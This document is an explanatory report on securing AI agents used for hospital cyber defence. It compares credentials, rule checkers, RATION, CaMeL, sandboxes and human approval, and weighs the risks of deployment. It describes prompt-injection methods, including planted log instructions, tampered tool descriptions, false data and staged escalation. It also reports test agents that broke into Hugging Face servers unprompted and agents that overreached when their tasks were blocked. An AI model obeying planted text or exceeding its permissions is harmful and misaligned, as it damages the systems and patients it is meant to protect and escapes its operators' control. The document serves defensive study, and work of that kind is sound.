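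Short-lived tokens protect better against theft than against prompt injection. The hospital can't know in advance which machine an intruder will attack, so the token service must be able to issue a token for almost any of them. If planted text leads the agent to try to isolate the wrong server, the agent will request a token for that server in the usual way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the operator has authorised. The token service is also one more system that has to keep running during an attack.

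### Fixed rules outside the model

An operator can put an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. The agent writes a structured request, such as "isolate the medication server for 30 minutes", and the program compares it with a list of rules. Under a default-deny policy, the program blocks any request that no rule allows.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They consider default-deny checks, which block any tool call that isn't explicitly allowed, the most important design pattern for agent security, because the checks still work when the model misbehaves or has read a planted instruction. AWS has a commercial interest because it sells security tools, but NVIDIA's testers reached a similar view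 by attacking agents. The most common defence they met was a prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with another model as judge. They got past it by claiming to be administrators, escalating in small steps, or hiding the attack in routine work such as installing a package. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its machine.

The hospital's rules might let the agent isolate up to five office laptops an hour but require a person's approval before it isolates any clinical server. This protects the medication server only if somebody has recorded it as clinical. Rules can also leave gaps that let an agent use one tool to get around a limit on another. NVIDIA warns that an agent with no right to run commands may still be able to write to a settings file that another program later executes.

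Most such rules also judge one action at a time. In *RATION* (2026), Du, Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

### Counting risk across a whole task

RATION is a form of risk-based access control, which limits the total risk an agent may accumulate during a task. A model identifies the explicit limits in the operator's request, such as the name of the only server involved. RATION then uses earlier harmless tasks of the same kind to set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number that change something, and the amount of text processed. By default, 95% of the earlier tasks fall within each threshold.

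While the agent works, an ordinary program blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the usual set. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

On DTap, a benchmark covering 14 fields of work, RATION reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 38.7% to 16.5%. When there were no attacks, agents completed 80.4% of their tasks with RATION and 80.7% with no defence. On three other benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded against RATION. When the researchers optimised attacks against it, their success rate on DTap's telecoms tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the genuine descriptions cut the rate to 1.2%. These results come from RATION's designers, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, so an independent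 test would be stronger evidence.

Du and colleagues also tested agents that were not under attack. In one scenario, a web page the agent needed did not exist. The agent did something unsafe, such as probing addresses the user hadn't mentioned, in 83.3% of undefended runs and in none of the runs with RATION. These were simple web tasks, but blocked tasks also triggered much of the overreach in the tests at OpenAI and AISI.

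However, RATION raises a threshold by half each time it intervenes. An agent that normally makes at most four changes per alert could make six after one intervention, nine after two and about 30 after five. This might interrupt a confused agent but would only delay a persistent one. The hospital could instead send held calls to a person, as the researchers also suggest. But a threshold based on quiet nights would then produce most of its approval requests during a major attack, when the right response needs far more changes than usual.

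### Separating the reader from the actor

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test of an agent's design. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

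The hospital's agent has all three, because it reads what the intruder typed, has access to a clinical network and can disconnect servers. It needs untrusted input to investigate the login, sensitive access to work outside a test network, and the power to change things to do more than give advice. Meta says an agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and should require a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". It concedes that the rule is hard to apply to background processes where waiting for a person is disruptive, as it is in much incident response, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

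*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's CaMeL design, which uses one model to read and another to decide what to do. At the hospital, the process would take three steps.

1. A planning model sees only the hospital's instructions and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the login record, finds out whether the pharmacist is travelling, and isolates the server if not.
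2. A reading model examines the login record and the pharmacist's calendar. It has no tools, and can only return answers to the program.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every action it checks the hospital's security policies, which might forbid isolating a server whose name came from text an outsider could write.

If the intruder has planted an instruction in the log to switch off the firewall, only the model that reads the log receives it, and that model can't add a step to the program.

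Several research teams have since compared CaMeL with their own designs. *Twin Agent* (2026) used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Du and colleagues used AgentDojo as well as DTap and AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more.

| Tested by | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with CaMeL | Tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
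|---|---|---|---|
| *Twin Agent* | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5%, 0.0% | 61.9%, 30.9% |
| Du and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 62.5%, 0.2% | 86.0%, 42.5% |
| Du and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7%, 0.2% | 68.3%, 0.0% |
| Du and colleagues | DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7%, 28.4% | 80.7%, 68.7% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but halved the number of completed tasks, partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. On AgentDyn, where planning in advance is least practical, CaMeL completed no tasks. Incident response is more like AgentDyn than like booking a hotel, since one odd login may lead to a second account and then to a machine nobody had thought about. DTap's attacks, which an automated attacker wrote for each environment, often succeeded anyway.

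CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it with five models on multi-step professional tasks, the completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), largely because the model has to write a whole program.

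CaMeL keeps planted instructions out of the plan, but it can't verify that the data is true. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false facts instead of instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent protected only by its model's built-in resistance, and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL. Someone who wants the medication server offline could log in to it from abroad with the pharmacist's stolen password. The program would find that the pharmacist was at home and isolate the server, as the hospital had instructed.

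The separation can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an attacker. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack in their main test succeeded. The fix lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. A hospital whose investigating agent writes reports for a containment agent would need the same fix.

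### Sandboxes and blocked outbound connections

If the hospital's agent finds an unfamiliar program on the medication server, it should examine a copy in a sandbox that holds no credentials and cannot connect to the hospital's other systems. A program like the one in Friendly Fire could then take over the sandbox, but there would be little there to steal or damage.

Blocking outbound connections hinders an attacker even after a successful prompt injection. NVIDIA's testers could make an agent's machine connect to theirs and then give it commands directly, but when outbound connections were blocked, they had to send everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound traffic except to a short list of necessary addresses, and enforcing this where the agent can't change it.

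Every address on that list is a possible way out, as the internal package store was for OpenAI's test agents. Some defensive work also needs outside connections, to look up a suspicious address, for example, or download a patch. And a sandbox can't contain the part of the agent that isolates the medication server, because that part has to affect the real network.

### Undoing an action and recording it

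The hospital can also make the agent choose actions that are easy to undo. Instead of shutting the server down, the agent could move it to a restricted part of the network where the wards can still read records but the server can't contact anything else. The move could expire after 30 minutes unless somebody extends it. The agent should save a copy of the server's state before it changes any files.

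Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. These backups protect against many kinds of failure, including a misaligned agent that tries to prevent recovery, as long as nobody later gives the agent access for convenience. They can't undo the theft of data, though.

A command may also be easier to undo than its effects. Reconnecting the medication server takes a second, but a nurse may already have given a drug without seeing the patient's allergy record. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) rates health care and critical infrastructure as areas where an agent's failure can do irreversible harm. That rating is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the hospital should classify actions by their effects on the ward, not by whether the software can reverse them.

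According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson also want circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a set limit. A circuit breaker doesn't depend on an analyst who may be tired, but an intruder who learns the limit could switch off the defence by provoking the agent into crossing it.

Finally, the agent should not be able to alter the record of its own actions. Each request, tool call and result can go straight to storage that accepts new entries but not changes. These logs don't prevent harm by themselves, but they help investigators reconstruct what happened and undo it. They also help staff learn what is normal for the agent. Rittenhouse and Johnson want at least 30 days of data before anyone tunes the alarms, so the agent will be working with untuned alarms during that time.

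### What each limit misses

The table compares how well the limits protect against honest error, prompt injection, stolen control (through credentials or updates) and misalignment. The judgements assume that each limit works as designed.

| Limit | Honest error | Prompt injection | Stolen control | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Defeat a copied token; miss tampered software that requests new ones | Miss misuse of rights the agent needs |
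| Separate reader and actor | Misses it | Stops planted orders; misses false data | Misses it | Misses a bad plan |
| Fixed rules on each action | Miss a permitted action on the wrong machine | Miss harm through permitted actions | Miss commands sent around the checkpoint | Miss harm through permitted actions |
| Limits on a whole task | Catch runaway repetition; miss a single bad action | Miss attacks that need few steps | Miss commands sent around the monitor | Miss a patient agent |
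| Sandbox, no outbound traffic | Miss errors on live systems | Contain hostile code; miss harm inside the network | Miss a stolen key used elsewhere | Miss an agent that finds a way out |
| Undo and separate backups | Repair most of it | Repair most of it; miss stolen data | Miss stolen data | Repair what somebody notices |
| Human approval | Misses plausible mistakes | Misses persuasive false evidence | Misses commands sent around the approval step | Misses a good cover story |
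| Logs the agent can't alter | Record it afterwards | Record it afterwards | Record it under the agent's name | Record the action but not the motive |

Combining limits fills many of these gaps, but most of the limits listed do not stop the agent from taking a permitted action in response to a convincing false alarm. Most also do not stop an administrator who has authority over the rules, unless the hospital requires a second person to approve any rule change.

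### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, have published joint advice on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The advice is not legally binding.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, opens by recommending that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the hospital's agent.

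Yet much of the document explains how to control agents that do riskier work. Its main recommendations for privileged agents are these:

- Give each agent its own identity, and issue just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions.
- Split the work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and don't let agents change their own privileges.
- Keep agents away from write access to logs, and have a person review any request to delete them.
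- Require human approval before high-impact actions such as system resets. The designers or operators decide which actions those are, never the agent.
- Begin with little access and autonomy, and add more only as tests justify it.
- Set the agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain.

In one of the document's examples, a defensive agent installs patches and has write access across the file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch on every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider has the right to ask for that. Several of the recommended limits would stop this, including a check on who is asking.

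The agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature. A hospital could reasonably follow the detailed recommendations and ignore the opening one, but it should do so knowingly. The document doesn't cover what happens to a patient, or a network, while the agent waits for a person.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, names risks rather than duties in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The risks include hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, tampered components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and rogue agents. The agencies list the Top 10 as further reading.

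NVIDIA's testers report only four recurring faults: missing access control, tools that allow arbitrary code execution, unrestricted outbound traffic, and secrets stored in plain text. Most are familiar from ordinary software and fall within OWASP's broader categories. NVIDIA's list is shorter because it records what worked against particular agents, mostly ones that staff use through a chat window. That makes it more useful for deciding what to fix first, but it does not cover misalignment, which OWASP and the agencies both include.

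### Speed and the people who approve

Critics can object that these limits remove the speed that justified using the agent. If the hospital's agent has to wake somebody before it isolates the server, the intruder gets perhaps forty more minutes. Most of the technical limits add little delay, since an ordinary program can check a rule in a fraction of a second. Human approval causes the long delay, so the objection is strongest if approval also adds little safety.

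Evidence suggests that human approval is an unreliable safeguard. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and skipping review when rushed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with human review had contributed in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

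People who do read the prompts may still decide badly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed every action themselves approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. For another group, an AI reviewer handled the safe-looking actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but the participants approved 46.1% of them.

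These participants were not security analysts and had no patients to worry about, so the percentages don't transfer to a hospital. Expertise may help less than hoped, though. People tend to trust a machine's recommendation over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found this bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

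An approver may also lack the information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not include what a person needs to know to judge it. A technician asked to approve "Isolate server MED-02" can't tell from those words that the wards depend on that machine, or that the only evidence for isolating it is one login. A better prompt would give the evidence, the effect on the wards, how to reverse the action, and what happens if nobody answers.

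Defenders of human approval reply that only rare, hard-to-reverse actions need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It always refuses some, always allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Sandboxes can reduce the number of requests further. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its approval prompts by 84%.

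At the hospital, the agent could immediately end the pharmacist's session, lock the account and block the foreign address, then ask the on-call technician about isolating the server. If the login was really the pharmacist on holiday, a phone call and an apology would undo most of the harm. If it was an intruder relying on that one account, the forty minutes would no longer matter much. The agent could probably respond this way to most suspicious logins, and in those cases the reply succeeds.

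But the gate depends on sorting actions correctly by risk, and doing this as the agent works is still mostly a research idea. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found no commercial product that adjusts its screening to the risk of each action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed rely on the user's approval, and that an AI reviewer is often the only alternative. Fewer prompts also don't guarantee more attention. Yan let a third group set standing rules in advance, which cut the prompts per person from 18 to about 11. These participants approved 66.8% of the prompts they saw about the seven excessive actions. The cause of this approval rate is uncertain, because they saw a different mix of prompts from the other groups and their earlier choices may have made them feel that the assistant was already under control.

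The reply also fails in the most dangerous cases. If the intruder is already spreading as fast as NotPetya did, locking one account won't help, and isolating the medication server may be both the most urgent action and the hardest to reverse. The hospital could prepare for this by having people approve the action weeks in advance, when they have time to think. Its doctors and technicians might agree that the agent may isolate a clinical server without asking if at least two separate sensors detect malware spreading from it, and that the wards will use printed records while it is isolated.

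People may be reluctant to commit in advance. Yan's participants could set each standing rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. A prearranged rule also gives an attacker a target, since anyone who can deceive both sensors can make the agent take the server offline. The hospital can limit that damage by having a fixed program reconnect the server after fifteen minutes unless a person objects, but if the malware is real, fifteen minutes may be too short.

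## Do defensive agents reduce total risk?

A hospital without a defensive agent would avoid all these compromises, but intruders would still attack it, and some would use AI. The agent is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### The argument for deployment

Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell defensive AI, argue for it by pointing to the threat from attackers. In May Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as its Mythos Preview. It said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. If Anthropic is right, a hospital that refuses to use AI won't stop attackers from using it against the hospital.

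They also argue that there are too few people to do the repairs. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard: in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Models can now find flaws in that code much faster than so few people can fix them. Automatic repair is quick and fairly cheap by comparison. In DARPA's contest, teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

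The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre, British government bodies with no AI products to sell, also want organisations to use AI to harden systems, detect threats and automate the response. According to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, organisations that prepare now can help defenders keep an advantage as models improve.

Fixing a flaw quickly may disarm attackers who already know about it. OpenAI found a flaw in the Firefox browser while testing GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers break into up-to-date products. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox to withdraw, and nobody demonstrated a successful attack on the browser. If OpenAI is right about the cause, several entrants were relying on a flaw that a model had also found.

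### Flaws found, fixed and installed

A flaw remains dangerous until the people who run the software install the fix. But the companies mostly publish counts of earlier steps.

| Programme | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scanning, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms confirmed 6,009 | 629 |
| Glasswing partners' own software, first month | Over 10,000 serious flaws | No total |
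| Claude Security, first three weeks | No total | Over 2,100 |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, March to June | No total | Over 70,000 marked by people, over 500,000 judged automatically |
| Patch the Planet, as of 22 June | Hundreds | Dozens |

The best record is the public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks flaws in open-source software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Outside firms had checked 1,862 of these, and the other 3,225 went straight to the maintainers and may include false alarms. Anthropic knew of 629 fixes but warns that users may not have widely installed them.

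By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Over the next five months, the share fixed doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known fix almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of those reports were recent and some were probably wrong, so this isn't a count of unfixed flaws, but the increase does suggest that maintainers are falling further behind.

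Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks even these figures overstate the programme's results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes beside the dashboard, with 15 added since September. But the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 in the same period, and Garrity has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic's work. The ledger is probably well out of date, and the true number of fixes is more likely to be several hundred than 217.

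His evidence on quality is harder to dismiss. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, accepted six as minor, and had yet to assess nine. That service sends maintainers findings that nobody has reviewed, so the curl result is compatible with the outside firms having confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings. It also shows how much work the review had been saving maintainers.

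Flaws are fixed much faster when whoever finds them owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Browsers usually update themselves, so most users probably received those fixes soon afterwards. Anthropic similarly explains the 2,100 fixes made with Claude Security by saying that companies were repairing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

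OpenAI's total of 500,000 fixed flaws is the largest figure and the hardest to interpret, because software marked them as fixed and OpenAI doesn't say how serious they were or how many it found altogether. The 70,000 that people marked as fixed are better evidence, though they too may include many trivial flaws.

Finding flaws without installing the fixes can increase risk, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, rather than 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a bug one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy protects users for less time. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and his data support this reasoning, with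 1,654 of Anthropic's findings marked by the company as duplicates by November.

Anthropic will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. But a hospital may run an affected open-source library inside a scanner that the manufacturer updates twice a year. The hospital benefits from the programme only if the manufacturer passes on the fix before somebody exploits the published flaw.

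### AI Now's case for keeping agents out

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Its main reason is that agents can confuse untrusted data with instructions, which is the weakness behind its Friendly Fire experiment. It doesn't expect better models to fix this.

AI Now recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data if at least one of these is true:

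- The agent can run any code it chooses.
- It has access to security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on.
- Its output goes into an automated process that doesn't clean the data first.
- Somebody uses its output to make decisions about security or safety.

Almost no defensive agent could meet all the conditions. The last one excludes even a code reviewer that runs in a sealed container and only writes a report for the security team. AI Now also doesn't accept human approval as a remedy, because busy people trust the machine or stop reading its requests. The studies of approval prompts described earlier largely support this.

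In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that a new model can't fix the problem but disagrees with the advice. He attributes the problem to agents that read untrusted data, run commands and reach sensitive systems in a single process, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He would separate those powers and enforce limits while the agent runs.

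A UK government trial gives this reply some practical support. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that teams looking for flaws in code got their best results when they gave models narrow tasks within a fixed process and had a human expert check anything important. In the trial, the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model.

AI Now's advice is too strict for scanning. A hijacked scanner in a sealed container can waste a few hours of an engineer's time or miss a vulnerability, but the vulnerability already existed, and the hospital can still look for it with other tools. The advice is much more persuasive for an agent that contains intruders, because that job requires the combination of powers that Mahammadli would separate.

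### How capable AI attackers are

AI Now also accuses AI companies of talking up the threat and then selling the cure. AISI's tests are a useful check on this.

One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the office part of that network, so it was never really tested on the industrial part.

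In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times. OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones seven times out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but at least three models can now finish The Last Ones.

AISI also measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models completed almost all of them, so AISI's test can no longer measure how far ahead the best models are.

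These networks were easier to attack than most real ones because the model started with access, nobody defended the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended organisation. Many organisations aren't well defended, though, and a rural hospital with one overworked technician may be more like AISI's simulation than like a bank.

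There is less evidence from real attacks. Claude carried out most of the intrusion campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, which compromised several networks. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* says Google has confirmed the first case of real attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In November, Google found an exposed server with an attacker's framework for researching flaws and turning them into weapons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). The discovery shows that somebody is building such tools, but not that the tools have worked.

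The breach of Hugging Face is stronger evidence of agents' ability to attack. OpenAI's test agents took control of production servers at a working company with its own security staff, and no human told them to. This partly answers the objection that AISI's networks had no defenders, although few criminals could afford to run as many agents.

Garrity offers a different reason for doubt. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that he traces to Anthropic. But the count would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers got to them, and attackers never use most published flaws anyway, so it is little evidence of how often attackers use AI.

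AI Now's suspicion of the sales pitch is fair, but models can now attack weakly defended networks on their own. It is still uncertain how often criminals use them this way. Better patching would also stop only some attacks, because intruders who log in with stolen accounts, like the gang that phoned a help desk for a new password, don't need a software flaw.

### Defence as a barrier against AI catastrophe

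Some people want strong automated defence to protect against more than ordinary crime. Terrorists might use a model to shut down a power grid, spies might steal a model from the company that made it, and a misaligned AI system might take over computers to run copies of itself. All three would have to break into computers, so well-defended computers could stop any of them, even if nobody had foreseen the plan.

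Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made an influential version of this argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means deliberately advancing technologies that protect people faster than those that help attackers. His examples included cyber defence. The "d" can also stand for "decentralization", because he wanted defences that don't depend on giving more power to central authorities.

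The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He wants people to use AI labour to make the world better at handling the risks from AI, and to do it while models are capable enough to help a great deal but not capable enough to overpower the precautions around them. He also considers the objections that people may be unable to judge the AI systems' work, that the systems may sabotage it, and that giving them enough power to help may also give them dangerous opportunities to go rogue.

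Carlsmith's last objection concerns safety work in general, but it applies directly to a defensive agent with administrator rights. An agent meant to stop a hijacked or misaligned AI system might itself be hijacked or misaligned. AI Now raises only the hijacking risk, warning that agents can expose users to the dangers they were meant to find.

Suppose a hostile AI system attacks an organisation in one year out of 100, and the defence fails against one attack in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, the organisation suffers a breach about once in 10,000 years. Now suppose the attacker and defender run on the same model, and whatever made the attacker hostile also makes the defender fail against half of its attacks. Breaches then happen about once in 200 years. In this invented example, the shared flaw alone makes breaches fifty times as frequent, even though the defence works just as well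 against other attackers.

When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the Hugging Face attack, in which the same model had taken part, the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. An organisation can reduce this risk by having a different company's model, or preferably an ordinary program, check what its defensive agent does.

The objection is also much weaker against patching than against live response. Once somebody has checked and installed a patch, it keeps working after the agent has lost its access, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's later behaviour. The remaining danger is a weakness hidden in the patch itself. A live-response agent has to keep its access for as long as it is in use, and the protection it provides depends on whether the agent can be trusted during an attack.

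### Comparing the losses

A simple rule is to deploy an agent if it prevents more expected loss than it adds. Expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would cause.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hospital group has a 5% chance each year of a serious breach costing $10 million, and an agent that responds without approval would prevent 60% of such breaches. The agent would reduce the expected loss from breaches by 5% × 60% × $10 million = $0.3 million a year. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year that the agent fails badly and causes $200 million of damage. That adds an expected loss of 0.1% × $200 million = $0.2 million a year. The agent would therefore reduce the group's total expected loss by $0.1 million a year, so on these numbers the group should deploy it.

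The fault could instead be in a model or update that many organisations share. Neighbouring hospitals then couldn't take the group's patients, and every specialist who could help with the repairs would be busy elsewhere. If this tripled the cost of the failure to $600 million, the agent would add an expected loss of $0.6 million and prevent only $0.3 million, so the group should not deploy it.

The group might deploy it anyway. If the extra $400 million falls on patients, suppliers and other hospitals, the group itself still gains $0.1 million while everyone together loses $0.3 million. Each buyer could make a sensible decision and still leave the country worse off, which is a reason for regulators to assess the total effect rather than rely on buyers' own calculations.

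Supporters of deployment can answer that benefits spread too. An agent that stops a worm like NotPetya at one company also protects all the companies the worm would have reached next. If each prevented breach saved three times the group's own loss, the agent would prevent $0.9 million in losses and would again be worth having. But most breaches don't spread like NotPetya, while a fault in a shared model is present from the start at every company that uses it. The argument is stronger for repairs to open-source software. Claude found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, that would have let attackers set up convincing fake bank websites, and one fix protects every device that installs it.

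The result also depends on what the hospital would do without the agent. If a conventional product with a few fixed rules would stop 40% of the breaches, the agent's added benefit is only the other 20 percentage points. It then prevents an extra $0.1 million in losses, less than the $0.2 million it adds even without any shared failure.

The 0.1% is the hardest number to estimate. In the original example, the agent breaks even at a 0.15% chance of failure a year. If agents fail independently, about 2,000 of them would have to run for a year without such a failure before anyone could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.15%. With the tripled cost, the break-even rate falls to 0.05% and the number of agents needed rises to about 6,000. Even that would prove little if all 6,000 used the same model, because they would all share any flaw that nobody had triggered yet. The vendor would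 probably also have replaced the model before the year ended.

### Scanning, proposing and responding

The same test gives different results for agents with different rights. The next table keeps the 5% chance of a $10 million breach and the 0.1% chance of a serious failure, and changes only how many breaches the agent prevents and how much a failure costs. It assumes that staff act on the scanner's reports and check the proposed patches.

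| | Scanning in a sandbox | Proposing patches | Responding without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches prevented | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Expected loss prevented | $50,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of a serious failure | $5 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss added | $5,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Net benefit | $45,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Net benefit if a failure costs three times as much | $35,000 | $40,000 | −$300,000 |

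For a single organisation considered alone, the most powerful of the three agents, the one that acts on live machines, is the best choice. Once many organisations can fail together, it is the only one that does net harm. The numbers here are invented, and different ones would change when this happens, but the cause is fairly general. A scanner's failure is limited to what it can read, and a reviewer can reject a bad patch, but an agent that acts on live machines can spread its failure to all of them.

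The scanner's result depends heavily on the sandbox. If an engineer runs the scanner on a laptop that holds keys to live systems, as in Friendly Fire, its failure could do as much damage as the response agent's. The patching agent's result depends just as heavily on the reviewer. Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding in Patch the Planet by hand because OpenAI admits that its models also produce many false positives. Without such reviewers, an agent that proposes patches belongs in the right-hand column.

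The evidence of benefit is also strongest for the agents with the least power. Nearly all the published results from Glasswing and Daybreak concern finding flaws and fixing code. When AISI had several models scan a test copy of its own systems, every model found something worth patching. The companies running Glasswing and Daybreak haven't published a comparable count of intrusions that an agent stopped by acting alone. The closest example comes from a bank in Glasswing. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped to detect and prevent a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million there, but doesn't say whether the model or a member of staff blocked the payment.

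Yet the main argument for letting agents act without approval, the need for speed, applies almost entirely to responding to attacks. AISI plans to add monitoring, endpoint protection and real-time incident response to its simulated networks, mainly to make the tests harder for attacking models. The tests could also measure how many AI-run attacks an automated response stops, and how many a simpler set of fixed rules would have stopped anyway.
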